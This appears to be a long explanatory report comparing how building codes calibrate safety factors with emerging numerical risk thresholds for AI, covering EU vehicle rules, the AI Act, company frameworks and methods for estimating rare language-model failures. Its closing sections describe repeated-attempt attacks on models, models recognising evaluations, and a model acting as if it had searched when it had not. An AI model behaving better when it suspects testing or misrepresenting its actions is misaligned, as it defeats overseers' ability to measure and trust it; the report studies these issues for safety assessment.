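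With a load ratio of 0.4, β ranged from 2.9 for a composite slab in a Latvian church, theatre or cinema to 6.8 for a masonry wall in a British sports facility. These values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 540 and 1 in 190 billion. No data could support the second probability, so in practice it means only "very strong". The comparison also mixes countries, materials, member types and combination rules, so it does not measure how much safer British buildings are than Latvian ones.

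For the most common uses, the calculated levels matched EN 1990's recommended indices. Markova and colleagues found weak spots mainly where crowds gather:

- composite members in churches, theatres and cinemas, and in concert and sports halls
- steel members in concert and sports halls
- timber members in all of these buildings and in other sports facilities, especially with the pair of load equations that became Rule 8.13

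They recommended further analysis and calibration of these national choices. They also wanted CEN to re-examine its recommended values and narrow the range of floor loads countries may choose from, because composite, steel and timber members designed for the lowest permitted loads were often below the target. Overall, they judged the level of reliability good, partly because a whole structure is usually more reliable than one of its members. This is somewhat reassuring for a member such as a theatre slab, but the members in these lists are in buildings where a failure could kill many people.

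### Why committees keep the simple factors

The committee for the second-generation EN 1990 knew the optimised factors but kept 1.35 and 1.50. Formichi (2025), in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, quotes the reasoning from the JRC background report. According to the report, designs with these factors on average meet the target of 3.8 over 50 years "with sufficient accuracy", and it calls the values a good and acceptable compromise. The two optimised alternatives it lists are the set with separate factors for wind, snow and imposed load, and a simpler pair of 1.20 for permanent load and 1.75 for all variable loads. It gives three reasons for caution about such a large change: the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need for it, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

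The doubt about theory is justified when it comes to the exact numbers. One correction to the maps changed the best snow factor from 2.52 to 1.96, and that change would be hard to explain to a profession that had just adopted the higher value.

Köhler and colleagues also point out that different countries have applied the different combination rules for about 20 years, and nobody has reported more failures as a result. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a difference in failures would be difficult to detect. Suppose 100,000 buildings, each with one critical member, stand for 20 years. At a β of 3.74 over 50 years, about four members would fail in those 20 years, and at 3.48 about ten. Many of these failures would not lead to a collapse, and gross errors would add several more. An investigator could easily miss a difference of six across a whole country. The record does show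 that none of the rules is disastrous, but it provides little evidence about rare designs, such as light roofs under heavy snow, where the calculated shortfall is largest.

The objective function leaves out the value of simplicity. Every added factor gives designers another chance to make a mistake. Engineers, software companies and universities also know the present rules, and a design office that has used factors of 1.35 and 1.5 for 20 years can often tell at a glance that a result is wrong.

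National choice limits what CEN could achieve by changing its recommended load factors. These factors are nationally determined parameters, so no country would have to adopt new values, and countries that have kept their own traditions might ignore them. Separate national decisions could increase the differences between countries that the Eurocodes were meant to reduce.

Committees also seldom calibrate. Slobbe and colleagues suspect that the researchers on the committees for individual materials find the method too complex. They add that most of the concrete factors lack sound background documents, and the experts they consulted gave contradictory accounts of which uncertainties the factor of 1.5 on concrete is supposed to cover. Without calibration, a factor that is too low can go unnoticed. Slobbe and colleagues' calibration showed that the existing factor of 1.5 should be about 1.8 for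 concrete members without shear reinforcement. A newer formula from fib predicts test results more accurately and needs a factor of only 1.36. At the same target, it allows about 13% more design strength than the old formula, so calibration together with better research would make these members safer than they are now, and cheaper than they would be with a higher factor on the old formula.

### The case for recalibrating

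When reliability is uneven, some structures contain material that adds almost nothing to safety. If load and strength follow lognormal distributions with a combined coefficient of variation of 0.17, a member with a β of 4.5 is about 13% stronger than a β of 3.8 requires. Köhler and colleagues call this inefficiency a major obstacle to sustainable development, given how much material builders use and how widely the Eurocodes apply. They argue that calibration could reduce the scatter in reliability while keeping the present average level of safety.

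Köhler (2024), in *Sustainability potential of safe structures*, attributes more than 20% of the world's man-made greenhouse gas emissions to construction. Köhler also cites an estimate by Müller and colleagues (2013) that if developing countries built infrastructure to Western standards, the emissions would use up about 35 to 60% of the carbon budget that remained until 2050 for limiting warming to 2 °C. At this scale, even a saving of a few per cent would be worthwhile.

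However, neither figure measures the waste from uneven safety factors, because much of construction's carbon footprint has nothing to do with load factors, and strength often doesn't determine a member's size. The calibrated factors would make some heavy floors lighter but some roofs and wind-loaded frames heavier. Whether Europe would use less material overall again depends on the weights, meaning how many structures of each kind would change. Both sides argue from carbon, since Formichi and colleagues warn that factors calibrated without the map margins would waste material.

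The case for recalibration rests on safety as well as savings. Even if the total amount of steel and concrete stayed the same, moving some of it from overdesigned floors to underdesigned roofs would prevent more failures than it caused.

Several proposals would achieve part of this gain without the full change. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends a lower factor on self-weight for materials whose weight varies little, and slightly larger factors for wind and snow. Neither change would require recalibrating the Eurocodes for individual materials. Nadolski and colleagues tested a factor that rises linearly with the variable load's share of the total load, so that a light roof gets a higher factor than a heavy one. The fib Model Code 2020 already has different factors for different types of load, and *Investigating calibration potential of load partial factors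 in fib Model Code 2020* reports that they make reliability more even, though the factors for permanent load could be improved.

These modest proposals have better support than any particular optimised set. In both Köhler's and Formichi's calibrations, wind and snow need higher factors than imposed load, and permanent load could have a lower one, even after correction for the map margins. But their values differ too much to settle the second digit. Köhler suggests that countries make such changes themselves, in coordination, through their nationally determined parameters, so a government that finds the evidence persuasive does not have to wait for the next edition of EN 1990.

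## Which rules for AI systems already contain numerical failure targets?

Since 2022, the European Union has had a numerical failure target for one kind of AI system, driverless vehicles. The target appears in a footnote, and manufacturers may use a different number if they can justify it. EU rules for general-purpose AI, the models behind chatbots and software agents, require developers to decide which risks are acceptable but leave any numerical targets to them.

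### Deaths per hour of driving

A manufacturer that wants to sell a vehicle in the EU needs type-approval, an authority's confirmation that the design meets the rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* contains the rules for driverless vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area or along a set route, and for cars that park themselves.

The main text sets a relative standard. The vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", which means a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service and situation. The manufacturer must define its own acceptance criteria and, where the data exist, take into account accident records, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

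The footnote, attached to the words "existing accident data", suggests that manufacturers could consider an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. They may use other metrics and methods if they can show that the vehicle is no riskier than comparable services.

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one death in 10 million hours. If 1,500 driverless taxis each drive ten hours a day, they cover about 5.5 million hours a year, and the criterion allows roughly one death every two years. With 150,000 taxis, it allows about 55 deaths a year. Because the criterion limits only the rate per hour, the number of deaths it permits grows with the fleet. It is also stricter per kilometre for fast vehicles, because a truck at 90 km/h travels three times as far in an hour as a shuttle at 30 km/h.

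Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, observe that the regulation defines what makes a risk unreasonable but does not define "risk" or "safety". They still see good reasons for a relative standard. Developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road, and a vehicle cautious enough to remove all risk would hardly move. A rule that demanded absolute safety could keep the technology off the market.

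The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the annex containing the footnote, so the figure of 10⁻⁷ remains. The amendment mainly adds requirements for automated parking, as a step towards lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. A self-parking car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. This absolute rule is practical because a car can nearly always stop in time at parking speeds.

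### Fixed rules and residual risk

For most traffic situations the regulation contains fixed rules and no probabilities. Suppose another car cuts in front of a driverless one. The driverless car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at the current speeds, is more than:

v / (2b) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, b the maximum braking deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts, and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For passengers wearing seat belts, the European Commission assumes a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a build-up of 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the result is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. An authority can check this on a test track without calculating a probability, much as an engineer checks a beam using partial factors.

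The footnote's number, however, covers the danger that remains after these rules are applied and, unlike a structural target, is not the source of the rules. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, voluntary guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain that some collisions will be unavoidable in situations outside those rules. The manufacturer estimates the risk in each such situation, combines the estimates into one global residual risk, and compares it with the threshold.

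An invented example shows the arithmetic for a city shuttle:

| Situation | Frequency per hour | Probability of a collision | Deaths per collision | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs out from behind a parked car | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Heavy rain hides a cyclist at a junction | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is 7 × 10⁻⁸, which is below 10⁻⁷. The rain situation contributes more even though it is ten times rarer, so the manufacturer would do best to improve the sensors. Any situation missing from the list adds nothing to this total.

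Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding up residual risks "is not suitable" and can lead to wrong conclusions, because the remaining dangers mostly arise in unusual conditions. They offer three approaches, which manufacturers can combine:

- Simulate many variants of each situation and weight the results by how often the situation occurs on real roads.
- Replay recordings of entire test trips with the current software, estimate the collisions it would have had, and compare the rate with that of human drivers.
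- Test only on real roads, but split a failure into parts that testers can measure separately.

The last approach depends on failures being independent. Suppose a vehicle hits a pedestrian only if its camera and radar both miss the person, and each misses one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one person in a million. But if all the misses happen in fog, which accounts for 1% of the driving, each sensor misses one person in ten in fog. Even if the misses are independent there, both sensors miss one person in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times the first estimate, although each sensor's overall miss rate is the same.

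The guidance gives the figure of 10⁻⁷ little weight. Ciuffo and colleagues call it "merely one example" and prefer a separate threshold for each use, because the figure averages over a whole transport system. A robotaxi, for instance, would be compared with taxis, and an automated truck with trucks. Where suitable data are missing, a manufacturer may rely on expert judgement.

Accident statistics also mix careful drivers with careless ones. If careless drivers cause half the deaths in a small share of the hours driven, a careful driver's rate is close to 5 × 10⁻⁸, half the footnote's figure. Manufacturers can allow for this by setting a stricter limit. Ciuffo and colleagues add that the public may tolerate fewer crashes from automated vehicles than from human drivers, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

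### Accepted practice on roads and in buildings

The vehicle criterion comes from accepted practice, as the American building targets of 1980 did. Society already tolerates some road deaths, so a new type of vehicle that causes no more should be acceptable. But model errors largely cancel in code calibration, and they don't in the vehicle comparison. A manufacturer compares deaths from human driving, counted by authorities, with deaths from its own vehicle that it has partly simulated. If simulated pedestrians behave more predictably than real ones, the vehicle looks safer than it is, and the data on human driving contain no matching error to offset this.

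The road figure, however, covers actual deaths from every cause, including drunk, tired and distracted driving, whereas a structural target excludes gross errors. Anyone can later compare an automated fleet's record with the criterion. The regulation supports this by requiring manufacturers to notify authorities of serious collisions without delay and to report every year on how the vehicles perform in traffic.

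A structural code committee calibrates safety factors once for everyone, whereas under the vehicle regulation each manufacturer proposes its own criteria and an approval authority judges them. Two robotaxi companies in the same city could therefore work to different limits.

### General-purpose AI in the EU

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The article doesn't set an acceptable probability of harm. The best-known number in this part of the Act is 10²⁵, the amount of training computation above which the law presumes that a model has systemic risk. This threshold determines who has to follow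 the rules.

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, although this is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online edition of the code. The part on large-scale risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets out a procedure:

1. The provider estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix or a number.
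2. It defines risk tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and rest on the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do now. Risk estimates may be part of the definition, but don't have to be.
3. It applies the tiers with a safety margin and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If the answer is no, it must reduce the risk and assess it again before proceeding. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

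These steps set no number. The chapter's example of a numerical estimate is "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage", with letters in place of figures. In their forecasts, providers must estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and they may give the answer as a probability distribution. They can therefore estimate the probability that a capability will arrive by a given date without estimating the probability of the harm it could do.

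The safety margin has the same purpose as a partial factor. It must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and users who get around safeguards. But another engineer can check the size of a partial factor of 1.5, whereas the AI code requires only a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk".

This flexibility is easier to defend for AI developers than it would be for builders. Partial factors exist because many thousands of engineers need a rule they can apply quickly. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. An authority with enough staff could examine each company's reasoning individually. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the same experts ask the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

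### Laws and commitments outside the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how probable such an incident must be for the risk to be material. The act requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

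In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the US federal government vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026). Three months later the vetting framework was still secret, and advocacy groups asked the White House to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Nobody outside the process could check whether the framework contained numerical criteria.

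At a 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies voluntarily committed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company may define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the way people use the model. The commitment therefore does not require companies to express their thresholds as probabilities.

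### Company frameworks

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of limit a developer could use to decide whether a model is safe enough. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through a cyberattack, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop.

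By mid-2024 three companies had published frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three set thresholds for capabilities, such as those related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do. Koessler and colleagues found that the companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was, though Anthropic planned to consider likelihood later.

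The later revisions of the Anthropic (October 2024), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025) frameworks still tie safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI's has two levels, "High" and "Critical". Both describe what a model can do, but the probability of a disaster also depends on who has access to the model, which safeguards are in place and how well possible victims can defend themselves.

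A framework that ignores likelihood can be too strict about a capability that looks alarming in a test but that few people want to misuse, or too lax about a modest capability that millions of people have. Thresholds in different fields may also allow very different levels of risk without anyone noticing, as American allowable-stress rules did for brick walls and steel beams.

### Letting risk limits inform capability limits

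Koessler and colleagues propose that developers set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether to train or release a model. Risk thresholds would correspond to a structural code's target reliability index, and capability thresholds to its partial factors. Koessler and colleagues find a similar approach in American nuclear regulation, where officials use general safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements.

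The link between the two thresholds is a risk model, which traces the path from a capability to the harm. In a very simple one, n groups attempt an attack each year, the AI model raises each attempt's chance of success by d, and safeguards stop a share s of the misuse. As long as the result is small, the increase in the annual probability of an attack is about:

n × d × (1 − s)

Suppose society accepts an increase in risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, two groups try each year, and there are no safeguards. The model may then raise the chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000 per attempt. If safeguards stop 90% of the misuse, the limit is 1 in 2,000. The capability threshold is the test result at which experts believe the model gives that much help. These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 20 groups try instead of two, the limit is ten times lower.

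This dependence is the main reason why Koessler and colleagues don't want release decisions to depend on risk thresholds alone. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. Capability tests are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. For now, a risk estimate above the threshold might oblige a company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically stopping a release.

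Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in writing the number down. A limit in deaths or dollars lets a company compare spending on cyber safety with spending on biological safety. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. A company that wants to release a model may then look for a low estimate instead. The researchers suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies break a scenario into stages and ask different assessors about each. Using different assessors makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but small underestimates can still multiply into a large one. If five assessors each estimate half the true probability of their stage, the final estimate is 1/32 of the true value.

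Critics also object that general-purpose AI is like electricity, whose producers cannot foresee every use or be held responsible for it. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but think a threshold should therefore specify clearly which harms it covers. For example, it could include direct harm to users and harm from malicious use but exclude job losses.

Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cybercrime, the limit would usually apply to the increase in risk, not the total. The increase has to be measured against a baseline, which is hard to choose. If each company measures its model against a world that already contains its competitors' models, every release may look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. Structural engineers don't have this problem, because a beam's failure probability doesn't depend on the beams other firms have sold.

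The EU's Code of Practice followed in 2025 with similar priorities. It requires capability tiers and lets providers include risk estimates in them. Providers must justify how their tiers keep risk acceptable, but they don't have to first state a level of risk and derive the tiers from it, as the proposal recommends.

### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds and consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them, but they leave the number open. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison with four other industries, likewise look to established practice. These are the aviation and nuclear limits that the two papers cite:

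| Industry | Event | Limit | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, United States | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
| Nuclear, United States | Damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| Nuclear, United States | Large release of radioactivity | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| Nuclear, France | Reactor failure | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
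| Nuclear, United Kingdom | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ | Koessler and colleagues |

Between the two British limits, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Behrens and Özcan note that British regulators rely more on this case-by-case principle than on strict numbers.

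In all four industries, which also include food and pharmaceuticals, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies must prove that they meet it, and inspectors return to check. AI companies, by contrast, mainly govern themselves. Behrens and Özcan point out that several industries got their limits only after a disaster. For example, the United States passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

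The limits in the table can't be applied directly to AI, because how strict a limit is depends on its unit. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is strict for an aircraft, which flies a few thousand hours a year. If 100 million people each used a chatbot for an hour a day, their total use would be 36.5 billion hours a year, and the same limit would permit about 36 catastrophes in that time. A limit per model per year avoids this problem, but a company could then raise its total allowance by dividing one product into many models.

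It also matters whether a limit covers each danger separately or all of them together. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the previous total of 90. An AI developer that applied one limit separately to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would accept roughly three times that limit overall.

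Other regulators also set very different limits for large accidents. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the limits reported by Koessler and colleagues range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, a factor of 100,000. British officials consider 10⁻⁶ acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss officials consider 10⁻⁹ unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of the difference may come from scope, since a country's entire transport of chemicals involves far more activity than a single tunnel.

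Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They calculated how much economic benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

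Regulators agree more about limits on individual risk, and many use a limit of one in a million per year for a person's risk of death. But such a limit does little to distinguish scattered deaths from a single catastrophe. If AI exposed all eight billion people to this risk, about 8,000 would die in an average year. A one-in-a-million annual chance of an event that kills everyone would give each person the same risk, so it would also meet the limit. Limits on large accidents are meant to separate such cases, but the standard diagram that Koessler and colleagues reproduce stops at 10,000 deaths. A limit for a global catastrophe would therefore have to extend far beyond the accidents for which regulators have set numbers.

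## Could a failure target for AI be calibrated as a building code is?

A committee could calibrate a target for an AI system's common, well-defined failures, such as wrong answers from a billing assistant. It could not yet do so for catastrophes, because AI lacks most of the conditions that made calibration possible for structures:

| Condition | Structural codes | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A defined failure event | The load effect exceeds the resistance | Clear for some tasks, a matter of degree or opinion for others |
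| Measured inputs | Material tests, wind and snow records | Test scores and logs of use, which are mostly private |
| An agreed probability model | The JCSS Probabilistic Model Code | None |
| A record of accepted designs | Generations of buildings | A few years of products and little data on serious incidents |
| Mostly independent failures | Roughly true, except in earthquakes and storms | Untrue when every copy has the same flaw |
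| A stable technology | Steel and concrete change slowly | Developers replace models within months |

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A chatbot can fail by being wrong, rude, evasive or dangerous, and two users may disagree about whether an answer was a failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a claim about reliability can still be precise if it specifies the users, the task, the severity of failure and the software version.

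Zhao's example is an assistant that answers billing questions but cannot change accounts. The operator accepts it only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private data. If tests give an estimate of 1.8% with an upper confidence limit of 2.9%, the evidence is insufficient because the upper limit exceeds 2.5%.

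That limit is far looser than any structural target for collapse, and the failure rate gets harder to measure as failures get rarer. A collapsed beam is obvious, but a person or another AI model has to judge whether an answer was a failure. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 good answers as failures. A million answers would then include about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms, so the measured rate would be about a hundred times too high unless someone reviewed every flagged case.

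### The burden of direct testing

The obvious way to verify a failure rate is to run the system and count. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, this chance must be down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

For Zhao's limit of 2.5%, this means 120 conversations without a serious failure. For the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for driverless vehicles, it means 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about eight years to reach that total. A single death raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. A software update that changes how the vehicles drive may restart the count.

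The same calculation applies to structures. EN 1990's target annual failure probability for an office beam is 1.3 in a million, and verifying it directly would require about 46,000 beams to stay in service for 50 years without a failure.

They avoid this by measuring load and strength separately. If engineers break 100 of the hanging rods in a laboratory, they know the average strength to within about 1.2 kN. Even if the true average is 1.2 kN lower than they measured, β drops only from 3.8 to about 3.7, and the failure probability rises by a factor of 1.6. Weather stations and floor surveys provide the load data. Engineers then use agreed probability distributions to extrapolate from both sets of measurements to the rare case in which a high load falls on a weak rod, so they don't need to see a rod fail in service.

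For AI, the nearest equivalent of a load is what software engineers call the operational profile, meaning the kinds of request a system receives and how often it receives each. The equivalent of strength would be the probability that the model handles each kind correctly. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's tasks were of the first kind and 20% of the second, about 84% of the answers would be correct, compared with about 62% if the proportions were reversed.

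The parallel is weaker for combining load and strength. A slightly higher load on a rod produces a slightly higher stress, so tests at a few loads help predict the stress at loads in between. Language models are less regular. Sclar and colleagues, whose experiment Zhao describes, changed the format of prompts without changing their meaning, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that handles one request will handle a similar one.

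### Extrapolating to rare failures

Several research groups have tried to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure, some with the mathematics that engineers use for storms and collapses.

A model can answer the same query differently each time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the share of those answers that show the unwanted behaviour. They measure it for a small set of queries and extrapolate from the ten highest values to the worst query in a much larger set, assuming that the upper tail has a Gumbel shape.

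If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking Anthropic's Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The choice of distribution mattered even more than it did for the hanging rod. In forecasts of how often queries would exceed a set level of danger, the typical error was a factor of six or seven with the Gumbel tail and more than 2,000 with a lognormal distribution.

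Another approach makes failures more common and then corrects for the increase. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. They found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift a query's probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to a model's overall risk.

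A third method comes from engineering reliability analysis. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define failure as a margin that drops to zero or below, as engineers do with g = R − E. Their margin is a threshold minus the severity of the model's response. To estimate a small probability, they use subset simulation, which Au and Beck published in 2001:

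1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and keep the 10% with the most severe responses.
2. Generate new prompts close to those, keeping only ones that are at least as severe.
3. Keep the worst 10% of the new set, and repeat until enough responses cross the threshold.
4. Multiply the shares together.

One of their failures is a runaway response of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, reached this threshold in the fourth round, when 33.5% of responses crossed it. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 evaluations. Ordinary random testing would have found about one such response in the same number.

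Eshra and colleagues used randomly drawn strings of 40 tokens as prompts, and they warn that the results do not predict failure rates in real use. When they drew the prompts from a different distribution, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. The JCSS dealt with a similar problem by prescribing standard models for wind, snow and floor loads. An AI committee would need standard models of what people ask, and would have to revise them as habits change.

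Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, come closest to measuring the real load. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had a new model write a replacement. Another model graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their data covered about 1.3 million conversations, and after each release they compared their forecasts with what happened.

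Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. In 35 of every 100,000 cases, rather than the predicted 1.7, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates, although they were better for most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

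Measuring rates this low is useful for improving a product. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models with more than 99.9% accuracy still differed in failure rate by up to a factor of 2.4. But none of these experiments estimated the probability of a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. Eshra and colleagues confirmed their method against direct sampling only for failures common enough to count, so nobody knows how accurate it is for much rarer ones.

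### One flaw in a million copies

A limit per answer, like the hourly limit in aviation, permits more failures as a model answers more queries. Angell and colleagues point out that if a model answers a million queries a day and one answer in a million is harmful, it will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

A limit per year avoids this but leaves a more serious problem. Suppose a million buildings each have a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in any year. On average, one collapses each year. If the collapses are independent, there is a 37% chance that none collapse in a given year and about a 1 in 9 million chance that ten or more do.

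Now suppose a million copies of one AI model share a flaw, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that something triggers it in all of them at once. Each copy meets the same target as each building, and the average is still one failure a year. If each failure killed one person, the expected number of deaths would also be the same. But a limit on accident frequency that falls with the square of the number of deaths, and allows one single-death accident a year, would allow a million-death accident only once in a trillion years. The shared flaw would exceed that limit by a factor of a million.

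Structural failures can also share a cause. An earthquake shakes every building in a town at once, and several steel box-girder bridges of the same generation collapsed around 1970. But buildings differ in design, age, site and workmanship, whereas copies of a model are identical. Some AI failures are still local, such as a wrong answer to one user's unusual question, and testers can count these much as they count weak rods. The danger comes from causes that affect many copies at once, such as a faulty update or an online post explaining how to defeat safeguards.

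Dependence also weakens the evidence from testing. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Suppose testers collect 20 responses from each of 100 users, and the correlation between outcomes for the same user is 0.3. A standard formula divides the total by 1 + 19 × 0.3, so the responses are equivalent to about 300 independent trials. If the same trigger sets off a flaw in every copy of a model, running a million copies for a year may give no more evidence about that flaw than a single trial.

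### Attackers and tests that models recognise

Unlike wind loads on a building, attacks on an AI system are aimed at its weaknesses, and an attacker whose request fails can rephrase it and try again. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests without any special tricks. When the researchers took one standard answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

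An average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger from misuse, because attackers concentrate on the requests that work. Zhao concludes that security needs separate arguments about the worst case, since attackers can choose their inputs in response to the defences. Jones and colleagues likewise leave adaptive attackers out of their forecasts. A more useful limit for misuse might be a minimum effort for a successful attack, such as the number of attempts or hours a skilled team needs.

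A steel specimen also behaves the same in a testing machine as in a building, whereas an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. In separate sessions, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In 1.2 to 26.8% of cases in tests designed to reveal deception and similar behaviour, the model under test mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. The rate in real use was 0.018%.

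A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But suppose a model always behaved well when it suspected a test, and otherwise failed once in 1,000 times. If it suspected a test in 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations, testers would measure about 1 failure in 100,000, while users would experience nearly 1 in 1,000. A partial factor covers scatter around a test result, but it can't cover this error unless somebody knows how large the error might be.

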